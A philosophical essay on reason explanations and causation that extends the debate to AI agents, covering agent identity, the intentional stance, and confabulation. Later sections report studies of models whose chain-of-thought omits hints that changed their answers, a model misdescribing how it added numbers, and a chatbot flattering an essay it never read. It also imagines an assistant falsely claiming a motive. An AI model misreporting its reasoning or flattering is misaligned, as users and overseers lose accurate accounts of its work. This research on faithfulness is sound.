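But a neuroscientist can say that the average firing rate made the difference, rather than the exact sequence. In the first table, she could likewise cite the property of being in N1, N2 *or* N3, which is present in the same rows as the woman's intention and so makes the same difference. If scientists found a natural property that N1, N2 and N3 share, as the monkeys' firing patterns share an average rate, they might even say that this property is the intention, and List and Menzies do not rule this out. Their argument shows that a very detailed description of the brain can miss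 what made the difference, but not that every description of the brain does. It therefore can't establish Hornsby's claim that no account of the brain could explain what a reason explanation explains.

### Does Kim have a different kind of causation in mind?

Kim would deny that any of this refutes the exclusion principle. By "cause" he means something that *produces* its effect, and he thinks production is a stronger relation than difference-making. Perhaps the woman's neurons produced the movement of her leg, and her intention merely happened to be present in the right rows of the table.

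List and Menzies complain that Kim doesn't explain what production is. If he means that the cause is sufficient for the effect in a wide range of circumstances, his account gives the wrong result when a man takes a contraceptive pill. Taking the pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but nobody thinks it is why he doesn't. Kim could reply that a pill which does nothing doesn't produce anything, so production can't just be sufficiency. That seems fair, but he would still have to say what production is.

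Even if we understood production perfectly, we would probably still need difference-making. To explain how a clock works, we have to say which parts push on which, and also which features of those parts matter. The colour of the wheels, for example, doesn't matter, because changing it wouldn't stop the clock. Woodward argues in *Mechanisms revisited* that purely mechanical conceptions of causation can't replace difference-making ones, even when we are describing mechanisms.

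Hornsby can worry less about production than List and Menzies do, because her causal "because" doesn't require it. If Kim showed that only neurons produce movements, he would refute the causalists who think that beliefs and desires produce them, but not Hornsby. She needs only the claim that the woman would not have boarded if she had not wanted to avoid her creditor.

In her 2015 paper, Hornsby treats production as the exercise of a power rather than a relation between two events. A woman pushing a cart is exercising a power to move things, and the cart has a corresponding liability to be moved. Hornsby takes this view from recent philosophers who, inspired by Aristotle, explain causality by the powers of things. Someone who agrees with Kim will ask whether the woman's power to push leaves anything for her neurons to cause, or the other way round. Hornsby could answer that the neurons enable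 the woman to push, but as we saw with the motor cortex, it is hard to show that they *only* enable her.

### Is this what Hornsby wants?

Interventionism does suit Hornsby's view in several ways. The variables can be facts about a whole person, such as whether the woman wants to avoid someone, so we don't have to suppose that she contains an item called a desire. The method also works when there is no event. We can ask whether the man would have answered the telephone if he had wanted company, even though his not answering wasn't an event. We can also ask whether the woman waiting for a bus during a strike would have left if she had believed there was a strike, even though it is hard to describe her lack of that belief as an item inside her.

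But we can use the same method on a thermostat. Suppose the heating comes on because someone set the thermostat to 20°C in a cold room. The setting might be the position of a metal strip or a number stored in a chip. If the heating would have come on with either, the setting made the difference, not its physical form. So the thermostat also has a higher-level state that makes a difference when its realiser doesn't, but nobody thinks the thermostat saw a reason to turn on the heating.

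Even when an explanation is about a person, the method can leave out what makes it a reason explanation. Suppose a nervous speaker wants to sound calm so badly that her voice shakes. If she hadn't cared how she sounded, her voice would have been steady. Her desire therefore made a difference, and it is a fact about the whole person, but she didn't make her voice shake in order to sound calm. She is like Davidson's climber, except that the result is the opposite of what she wants.

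An interventionist can answer that he was explaining causation, not action, and that an account of causation should cover thermostats. He can also consider several changes. If the woman had believed that walking into a shop was a better way to avoid her creditor, she would have gone into a shop. If she had learned that he was on the bus, she would have stayed at the stop. In each case she does what makes sense given what she wants and believes. By contrast, if the speaker had believed that a shaking voice sounds confident, her voice would not have become steady just because a steady voice now seemed less suitable.

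This distinguishes the woman from the speaker without anyone having to find a special process in the brain. But we can see what the woman's responses have in common only by noticing that they would all be reasonable things for her to do. They would be difficult to pick out from her leg movements alone, since walking into a shop and staying at the stop look nothing alike. So Hornsby can accept the interventionist account of the causal "because", but she will still say that we need to understand what makes sense to a person before we know which changes to look for. An interventionist has no obvious reason to disagree.

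### Child: explaining without naming the cause

William Child also thinks that an explanation can be causal without reporting that one item caused another. In *Economics, Agency, and Causal Explanation* (2020), he says that we give a causal explanation whenever we tell part of a causal story that makes something intelligible. If a wine glass breaks, we might say that someone hit it with a hammer, that it was fragile, that the washing-up water was too hot, or that the soprano had a piercing voice. These are all causal explanations, though saying that the glass was fragile only tells us why whatever happened to it was able to break it, not what happened.

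Explanations of actions can work in the same way. Suppose someone climbed out of the window because the door was locked. Her action may have been triggered by noticing that it was three o'clock and time for her meeting. The locked door explains why noticing the time led her to climb out of the window instead of walking out of the door. Similarly, if Bob stands on his head to impress Claudia, seeing her approach may have triggered the headstand. His aim didn't occur first and trigger it, but it explains why seeing her led him to stand on his head.

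Child thinks that all these explanations must be causal because they explain why something *happened*. A non-causal "because" can explain why Mary counts as my sister-in-law, or why the British Museum *should* return the Parthenon Marbles, but not why anything changed. Child can agree with Dancy that acting in the light of a consideration is a basic relation that we can't analyse, since such a relation can still be causal.

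This is a good reply to Dancy, but it doesn't cover everything that Hornsby wants to call a causal explanation. When the man lets the telephone ring, his doing so isn't an event, so we can't argue that the explanation is causal because it explains why an event occurred. Child also assumes that actions have triggers, even if we don't mention them, which Hornsby doubts. In a standard example she considers, a man called Gus decides to turn on the light, and his decision is supposed to cause him to move his finger. She imagines Gus protesting that nothing caused him to move it, and that it was getting dark and he decided to turn the light on. She accepts that he might not have moved his finger if he hadn't decided to, but not that his decision set him in motion.

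Child answers worries like Kim's by arguing that physical and psychological explanations don't compete. When a driver buys a ticket from a parking machine, a physical story explains why parts of her body moved, and a psychological story explains why *she* bought a ticket. He contrasts this with astrology, which tries to explain why someone's marriage failed when we can already explain that well without the planets. Child still thinks the low-level physical facts determine all the others. He says that if two people could want different things without differing physically, what they wanted could make no difference to what they did.

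Explaining different things may not be enough to avoid Kim's argument. The driver can't buy a ticket unless her hand goes to the machine. If her wanting to park made no difference to where her hand went, it is hard to see how it could have made a difference to whether she bought a ticket. Child therefore also needs something like List and Menzies's result, to show that what she wanted can make a difference to both the movement of her hand and the purchase.

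### O'Brien: causes without causal explanation

Lilian O'Brien accepts that actions have mental causes but denies that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is causal explanation. She thinks that we can cite mental states that are causes of an action without explaining it causally. This is nearly the opposite of Child's view that we can explain something causally without naming its cause.

O'Brien's argument is about what people presuppose when they ask for someone's reasons. If I ask why you were late, I presuppose that you were late, so you don't have to tell me that. O'Brien thinks that someone who asks for the woman's reason for boarding likewise presupposes that her state of mind caused her to board. He wants to know what made boarding seem worth doing. The answer explains her action by telling him this, and it doesn't have to state the causal connection.

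That may describe most conversations well, since people rarely have causation in mind when they ask why someone boarded a bus. But the woman had two reasons, each of which would have made boarding seem worthwhile. Suppose a friend already knows both and asks which one she acted on. He may assume that something she wanted caused her to board, without knowing what it was. When he hears that she boarded to avoid her creditor, he learns nothing new about what counted in favour of boarding, but he does learn that she would have waited for the next bus if her creditor hadn't been there. So in this case, at least, the answer seems to give him new causal information.

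## Is an AI system the kind of thing that acts for reasons?

A thermostat's setting makes a difference to whether the heating comes on, but nobody thinks that a thermostat has reasons. AI systems that carry out tasks for people are harder to classify. Suppose Ana asks her company's AI travel assistant to get her to Edinburgh on Friday, and it books a train although there is a cheaper flight. Its records include a note that flying makes her sick, and without that note it would have booked the flight. Her colleagues will say that it booked the train because flying makes her sick. This sounds like the explanation of why the woman got on her bus, but it might only identify what made a difference to the booking, as we could do for a thermostat.

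If an action explanation tells us about the agent, as Hornsby thinks, we need to know what "it" refers to here.

### How a language model becomes an agent

The assistant is built around a large language model. The model takes in a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A sampling rule picks one token, the software adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats.

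The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a huge collection of numbers that its developers set by training. They first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then usually adjust the same weights using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of output that human raters prefer. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the weights stay fixed once training ends, so nothing Ana types changes them.

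A model like this only produces text. To make an agent, engineers add what *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a *harness*, which is code that writes the model's prompts, calls the model and keeps records. If the model outputs a request to search for trains, the harness runs the search, puts the results into the next prompt and calls the model again. Lin points out that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model only predicts the next token.

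### What would the whole agent be?

People could mean at least four things when they say that the assistant booked the train, and each suggests a different explanation.

| If the agent is... | Why did it book the train? |
|---|---|
| the trained weights | Training has made the model likely to follow preferences that appear in its prompt. |
| the running instance, meaning the series of model calls that dealt with Ana's request | Its prompt contained a note that flying makes Ana sick. |
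| the character, a considerate assistant who writes to Ana | It wanted to spare her an unpleasant journey. |
| the whole system, including its tools and stored notes | Ana told it in March that flying makes her sick, and it looked this up. |

The weights explain least about this booking. They contain nothing about Ana, and they may be in use at the same moment to answer a student's question about Descartes. We can cite a general tendency in them, as we can explain Jess's visit to the hospital by calling her a dutiful daughter, but a tendency isn't a consideration that anyone acted on.

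The running instance is a better candidate, because the note was in its prompt. But it didn't exist in March, when Ana mentioned her sickness, and it won't exist next week, so if Ana asks then why the assistant booked a train, a different instance will answer.

The whole system has the memory the instance lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues compare stored notes of this kind to a notebook that someone reliably consults, which some philosophers count as part of that person's memory. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) takes a similar view of agents that use a language model and record their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences. On this view, a sentence counts as one of the agent's beliefs because of the role the architecture gives it. The note about Ana would then be one of the system's beliefs.

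The choice of agent matters most when the parts have different information. Suppose the company forbids flights within Britain, and the harness deletes all flights from the search results before the model receives them. The system books a train because of the company's rule, but the running instance books it because its list contains only trains, and its prompt doesn't mention the rule. The character may still tell Ana that it avoided flying for her sake, which is false, since the system would have booked a train for anyone.

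The same thing could happen with people. If a manager hides the flights from a travel clerk, the clerk books a train because her list shows only trains, while the company sends Ana by train because of its rule. This isn't puzzling because we already know how to tell a clerk from a company, but we have no settled way to tell an AI agent from its parts.

On Hornsby's view, the whole system seems the best candidate for the agent. She objects to crediting parts of people with what people do, and no part of this system can book a train by itself. The weights do nothing until something runs them, and an instance without a harness only produces text. But Hornsby states her view for human beings, so extending it to the system is an inference, and the system is not much like a person. A woman is still the same woman after she changes jobs, but the company could switch to a competitor's model and keep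 the notes, or keep the model and delete the notes, and it is hard to say which would leave Ana with the same assistant. It is also hard to say where the system ends, since the booking depends on the railway's computers too.

### The intentional stance

We could try to avoid these questions by treating the assistant as Dennett treats thermostats, as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires help us predict what it will do. He calls this the *intentional stance*. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give Dennett's example of a chess program. It is usually easier to predict the program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by studying how it works. We don't have to find a desire inside the computer or decide which part of it has the desire.

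The stance works quite well on Ana's assistant. If she writes that she has found tablets that stop her feeling sick, we can predict that it will start offering her flights, and we don't have to know anything about its weights.

Hornsby thinks our attitude to one another can't be this stance. We can usefully take the stance towards a thermostat, although hardly any of the concepts we apply to people fit it. We might say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, but not that it is embarrassed or pretending. Our attitude to people involves the whole range of these concepts, so it must differ from a stance that is appropriate without them. This fits her distinction between people, who really have beliefs, and her word processor, which only behaved as if it did.

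Dennett thought people are special in that we can't help taking the intentional stance towards each other, whereas we can choose whether to take it towards a chess computer. He thought evolution had disposed us to do this. On Hornsby's reading, though, he saw the difference between people and other systems as only one of degree, in that treating a person as a rational agent is much more rewarding than treating a thermostat as one.

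We can't help taking the stance towards some things, but this is only weak evidence that they have minds. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Fluent language has a similar effect. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA turned users' sentences into questions by simple pattern-matching, and users felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. So Ana's colleagues may call the assistant considerate only because they find it hard to describe in any other way.

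Language models are awkward for both Dennett and Hornsby. When Hornsby published her objection in 2000, her examples of machines were such things as thermostats, chess computers and word processors. Ana's assistant apologises, asks her what she meant and defends its choices, so we can now use much more of our ordinary vocabulary when we take the intentional stance. Someone who agrees with Dennett should place the assistant far above the thermostat on his scale, whereas a follower of Hornsby has to say that most of this vocabulary still applies only "as if".

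Hornsby could defend this by arguing that the concepts depend on one another. We understand why Ana avoids flying partly because we know what it is like to feel sick and to dread it, and the assistant presumably dreads nothing. Hornsby does say that the people whose actions we explain are sentient and rational animals. But nobody thinks the assistant booked the train to avoid feeling sick itself, and it is less obvious that a thing must be able to suffer before it can take somebody else's suffering into account.

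Making the assistant cleverer would not settle whether it acts for reasons. Hornsby thinks that how clever a system is seems to be a different question from whether the stance is appropriate to it. She points out that parts of our visual system do in microseconds what would take a person without a computer years.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes a more demanding test than usefulness, which is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals. Ana's assistant would do well on a small version of this test if it avoided booking her flights however she worded her requests, but badly if adding a cheerful greeting were enough to get her one.

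### Keshet: sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide the outputs of language models at all. His main concern is moral responsibility, and he argues as follows:

1. Only an agent who can be committed to what she does is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something *to her*, which he calls intrinsic intentionality, and must be able to regard her actions as her own.
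3. An agent like this has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have no intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their outputs as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something to us but not to the thermometer, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a model's text is about things only in this derived way. The model has learned which tokens tend to follow which others, and he sees no evidence that it grasps what any of them mean.

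Keshet also argues that a model's ability to give different answers to the same prompt doesn't show that it makes choices, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an answer. He says the same about newer models that write out several lines of reasoning and keep the most consistent one, because they select among pieces of text by likelihood or by a score and do not weigh them as reasons.

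Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing, but a system that samples may still act for a reason. Random fluctuations in someone's brain may determine when she reaches for her coffee, and she still reaches for it because she is thirsty. Suppose Ana's assistant would book the nine o'clock train on some runs and the ten o'clock on others, but would always book a train as long as it had the note. The note would explain why she is on a train, even though sampling would explain why she is on the nine o'clock.

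Even if a description of how a model computes probabilities doesn't mention reasons, we can't conclude from this alone that Ana's assistant had none. A description of the woman's brain as she boarded her bus need not mention her reasons either, and we don't deny that she had any.

Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn by predicting human text and that sampling plays no part until training is over. This is true of the first stage, but reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the model using scores for its own outputs. We therefore can't describe the result only as a record of which words people tend to put next to each other, although none of this proves that the outputs mean anything to the model.

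His argument about commitment is stronger. A model may produce the sentence "one ought to keep promises" in one conversation and a defence of breaking them in another, and Keshet says that it can't reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but we can hold them to what they said. This is a good reason not to blame Ana's assistant if it books the wrong train. But a small child who can't yet answer for what she does can still go to the cupboard because she thinks there are biscuits in it. So a thing might act for a reason without being committed to anything in Keshet's sense.

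### Responding to reasons

Keshet accepts that an agent in a deterministic world could have free will if she responded to reasons, but he thinks language models don't meet this condition. *Against Coercion* (2026) disagrees. It requires only *weak* responsiveness, which even an agent who often makes bad decisions can have. It claims that current models arguably have some of this, because they couldn't cope with demanding conversations unless they could track what users want. It then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

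This is too quick. Flying makes Ana sick, which gives *Ana* a reason to take the train. The assistant tracks this reason, but it is the assistant's own reason for booking the train only if the assistant is trying to keep her from getting sick. The question we started with is whether the assistant is trying to do anything.

We can look for an aim by asking what else would have satisfied it. Suppose the assistant books the train so that Ana won't be sick. If her tablets made flying just as comfortable, it would have no reason to pay more for a train. If it still booked trains, it might only have learned to output "train" whenever "sick" appeared in its prompt. This test is like the one Sehon used to work out why someone was buying eggs. As with thermostats, passing it would not prove that the assistant has a mind, but failing it would be a good reason to stop saying that the assistant was trying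 to look after Ana.

We also can't assume that an AI agent acts on the information it has. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents moving around simple grid worlds described in text. The researchers estimated the agents' beliefs about the grid from both their reports and their internal states, and inferred from their behaviour how much they valued different actions. The results suggest that some failures came from how the agents turned information into action, even though the relevant information was available. The researchers add that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

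If we are willing to call such states beliefs, these agents can have a reason to do something without acting on it, as the woman did when her bus would have taken her to Westminster. So finding the note about Ana in the assistant's prompt isn't enough to show that the assistant booked the train because of it. We also have to find out whether the note made a difference.

### Cappelen and Dever: start with what the system does

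Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell a story about Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks why. The bank shows her a diagram of the system's ten layers of artificial neurons, with about 150,000 connections between them, and lets her watch the numbers pass through. She still doesn't know whether the score was due to her low income, the late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows fans of French film on Twitter.

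Cappelen and Dever think we should look outside an AI system to explain what its states are about. Philosophers call this kind of view externalism, and often illustrate it with names. My use of "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because of a long history connecting it with him, whatever is going on in my head. Similarly, SmartCredit's developers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given to millions of people, and because of this history its output of 550 can be about how risky it is to lend to Lucie.

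This could explain what the number means, but Lucie also wants to know how it came about. Even if SmartCredit has states about her income and about French film, she still has to find out which of them lowered her score. Her question is like asking which of the woman's two reasons moved her to board, and Lucie can't answer it from the history of the system's training.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Most writers argue about one mental capacity at a time, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cites their book as an exception. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They then rely on connections between mental capacities, so that if ChatGPT understands and answers questions, we should expect it to have beliefs and goals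 too.

Cappelen and Dever think that many sceptics commit a fallacy by concluding that a language model is *just* a text predictor because it predicts text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he is not just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might claim that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, he has assumed what he was trying to prove.

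This is a good reply to people who call language models "autocomplete on steroids", but it doesn't refute Keshet. He gives conditions for being an agent and argues that models don't meet them, so Cappelen and Dever have to show either that the conditions are wrong or that models meet them.

They also argue that we shouldn't infer from a model's mistakes that it has no mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and walk away mid-conversation, yet we don't doubt that they have thoughts and plans. That seems right, but it only removes one argument against machines having minds.

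The observations they start from are more questionable. They argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon wears off with ELIZA but doesn't with language models. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might just make the old illusion stronger. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that when a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is true and has its ordinary meaning. But they argue that the social conventions of language can explain this even if the chatbot has no mind or intentions. If they are right, a true and meaningful answer doesn't show that anyone understood the question.

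Hornsby would probably reject the conclusion of *Going Whole Hog*, but its method is close to her own. She too starts with what we ordinarily recognise people as doing, and doesn't think we must first find their beliefs in their brains. So she can't object that Cappelen and Dever ignore how ChatGPT works internally. She would have to say that ChatGPT lacks what we recognise in people, and her paper gives no test for deciding this in new cases.

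### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a language model's side of a conversation as role-play. "The assistant wanted to spare Ana an unpleasant journey" might then be true in the way that "Hamlet wanted to avenge his father" is true. It describes a character, whom we can understand without supposing that the model has a mind like ours.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a case that fits this. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it replied that it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link to one, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. The character ChatGPT played in the conversation praised the essay out of admiration for the writing, but admiration can't explain why the system produced the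 praise, because the system had not read the essay. Stone and Stojnić connect this kind of flattery with training on what human raters prefer.

An actor who plays Hamlet has reasons separate from the character's. We explain Hamlet's hesitation by talking about the prince, but the actor may pause in the middle of a line because he has forgotten it. When a language model plays a character, there may be nobody behind the character who has separate reasons. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) come close to this view in *Transforming Agency*, where they call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They think it can take part in tasks that have the structure of purposeful activity without having purposes or autonomous agency of its own.

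Role-play explains what chatbots write better than it explains what AI agents do. Nobody dies when an actor playing Hamlet stabs Polonius, but when Ana's assistant books a train, the company pays for the ticket and Ana takes the train to Edinburgh. We can't explain this only by what a fictional character wanted. The note about her sickness was in the system's records, not just in the story, so if it had an effect, it affected what the system did.

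## Are the reasons an agent gives the ones it acted on?

If Ana asks her assistant why it booked the train, it will probably answer that flying makes her sick. But it could give this answer just by reading its notes, even if the note about her sickness had not affected the booking. People can be wrong about their reasons too, as Davidson allowed in his example of the person who poisons Charles. Psychologists call it *confabulation* when a person sincerely gives a reason she did not act on.

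### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why they had chosen that pair, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the interviewers asked directly whether the position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

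In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning pairs like this raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

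Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses using general ideas about what causes what, and are right only when those ideas happen to fit. In one of their studies, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the passage's impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. So the students who read the description seem to have learned nothing from doing so about how it affected them.

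These results can't tell us how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They admitted this, and added that their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better than the people's reports.)

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks the people who chose the stockings may have been right about their reasons. He imagines a Professor Moody, whose moods affect his grading. In one mood he finds an essay's reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, and in another he might have found it imaginative. Sandis says Moody's reasons for the grade are what he noticed in the essay, and his mood explains why he saw it that way. Similarly, the position of the last pair of stockings may have led a woman to think it was smoother, and she may have chosen it for that reason. She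 would then be right about her reason, though wrong that the pair was smoother.

People do misjudge identical products in this way. Sandis discusses a market-research study in which housewives tried the same detergent in three different boxes, believing they were three products. The women reported that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and some said that it had ruined their clothes.

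*Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* takes the more usual view that people generally wouldn't have based their preference on a perceived reason, since the stockings were all the same. This doesn't follow if people can perceive differences that aren't there. If the woman already thought the last pair was smoother when she chose it, and chose it for that reason, her explanation is correct. If the idea occurred to her only when somebody asked why, she was confabulating. Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons only after people had announced their choices, so we can't tell from their study which happened.

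*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that researchers have tested whether people can introspect the *causes* of their decision-making, when they should have asked whether people can introspect the decision-making itself.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People's explanations are harder to defend in an experiment that Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the person's reasons. On three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

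People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Most people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that could only apply to their original choice, such as saying they chose a woman because she was smiling when the photograph in front of them showed a solemn one. On average, the explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can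 Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) later compared the wording of the two sets of explanations and found very few differences.

Politeness seems unlikely to be the main reason people don't mention the swap. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports a computer version in which 80 people could press a button marked "I actually prefer the other face". They still accepted the wrong face in 77% of swapped trials. In ordinary trials they pressed the button only 1.6% of the time. In a further condition, the computer made the cursor swerve to the wrong position but then showed, in that position, the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face in 59% of these trials, which suggests that they inferred their choice partly from where the cursor had gone.

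Johansson and colleagues mention the radical conclusion that if explanations of real choices look just like explanations of choices nobody made, people may be confabulating in both cases. But if a student who knows the answer and a student who is bluffing write equally fluent essays, it doesn't follow that both are bluffing. Sandis suggests that people may have had no reason for picking either face, and made one up because they assumed they must have had one. This could be true on many trials, but it doesn't fit the people who said they liked a smile that was only in the photograph they had originally chosen. They seem to have remembered something about their real choice.

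### When people know how they chose

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with the photographs, but had an expert interviewer help people describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, people detected the swap in 80% of cases. Many people who miss the swap may therefore have information about their choice that they don't ordinarily use.

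*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can know how they choose. In some of its studies, each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight the participant had given each attribute, then asked her how much weight she thought she had given it.

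The correlation between the weights people reported and the weights inferred from their choices would be about 0 if they had no idea how they had weighed the attributes, and 1 if they knew perfectly. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and was 0.57 in a similar study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists gave an average of 0.44.

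A person might get these answers right by noticing what she kept choosing, without any special access to her own mind. The researchers therefore showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The reports of the people who had made the choices explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. But the researchers had told these people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, an advantage that people in ordinary life may lack.

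These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. People would count size and traffic as reasons for choosing a home, but hardly anyone would count being on the right as a reason for choosing stockings. A person may know a good deal about how she weighed the considerations but very little about influences she would never treat as considerations.

### Authority over one's own reasons

Confabulation does not count against Hornsby's view that reason explanations tell us about the agent, because an explanation can be about an agent even if the agent is not the best person to give it. Suppose the woman says that she chose the stockings because they were smoother, but she had no opinion about this until the interviewer asked. Her explanation is false, but it is still about her. For it to be true, she would have had to think the last pair was smoother, and this would have had to affect her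 choice. So confabulation weakens her authority about herself, but not the idea that we explain what she did by saying what she thought and wanted.

These experiments do suggest that reasons explain less than we often assume. The woman picked out a pair of stockings because an interviewer had asked her to, and nobody doubts that explanation. But, as with the coffee and the muffin, there may be no reason why she picked that pair *rather than* an identical one. In that case she could truthfully have answered Anscombe's question with "No particular reason". A false but sensible reason is easy to believe because, like a true one, it makes the choice look reasonable. Davidson's challenge was to say how the two differ, and these experiments show that the agent herself can mistake one for the other.

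### How a model added 36 and 59

The company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found something similar in a machine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), its researchers traced how parts of the internal activity of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, affected one another as it produced answers. One of their examples was 36 + 59. The model did two calculations side by side and then combined them:

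1. One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and put the sum somewhere around 92.
2. Another path found the last digit. It responded to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, whatever the tens were, and gave a sum ending in 5.
3. The model put these results together. The only number that ends in 5 and is close enough to the estimate is 95.

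The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as it rules out 85 and 105.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to learn to do addition by getting answers right, and that nothing forced its explanation to match its method. The explanation seems to come from a common theory of how to add numbers, which resembles what Nisbett and Wilson said about people's explanations.

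The example does not show the model misreporting a reason for acting. Nobody asked it *why* it did anything, and it presumably had no reason for estimating the sum first. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is right, and carrying the 1 does show that. A teacher who asks a pupil may be satisfied with the school method even if the pupil did something quicker in her head. But the model's answer was a false account of what it did, although it was clear, sensible and what a person might have said.

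### Hints that go unmentioned

The model gave that explanation after it had already answered. Many models now write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer or act. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input, so one might hope that it is a better guide to why the model gave that answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes how other researchers cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes in them or paraphrased them to measure how *faithful* the chains were, meaning how well they represented the model's actual reasoning.

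In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Both models are now old, and the results vary with what researchers test. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although that study used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. The paper also cites a study that found chains of thought were still frequently unfaithful on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

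It is also unclear what a model's failure to mention a hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The researchers record a model's answer, then add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor prefers a different, randomly chosen option. They count only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, because otherwise there is no change for the hint to explain. They use another language model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint, rather than searching for a word like "professor", because a model might mention the professor only when checking an answer it had already reached. The paper also argues that, conversely, a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

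To see how this could be so, suppose Ana's manager remarks in an email that the nine o'clock train is the best one. The assistant doesn't mention the email. It writes that the nine o'clock will get Ana to Edinburgh before her meeting, and books it. Without the email, it would have written that the ten o'clock was cheaper and booked that instead. There are at least two possibilities:

- The email led the assistant to write about the meeting, and what it wrote about the meeting led it to book the nine o'clock. The assistant is then like Professor Moody. The consideration it stated did affect what it did, although it left out why that consideration came up.
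- The assistant would have booked the nine o'clock whatever it had written about the meeting. The sentence about the meeting then explains nothing, even though it sounds like a good reason.

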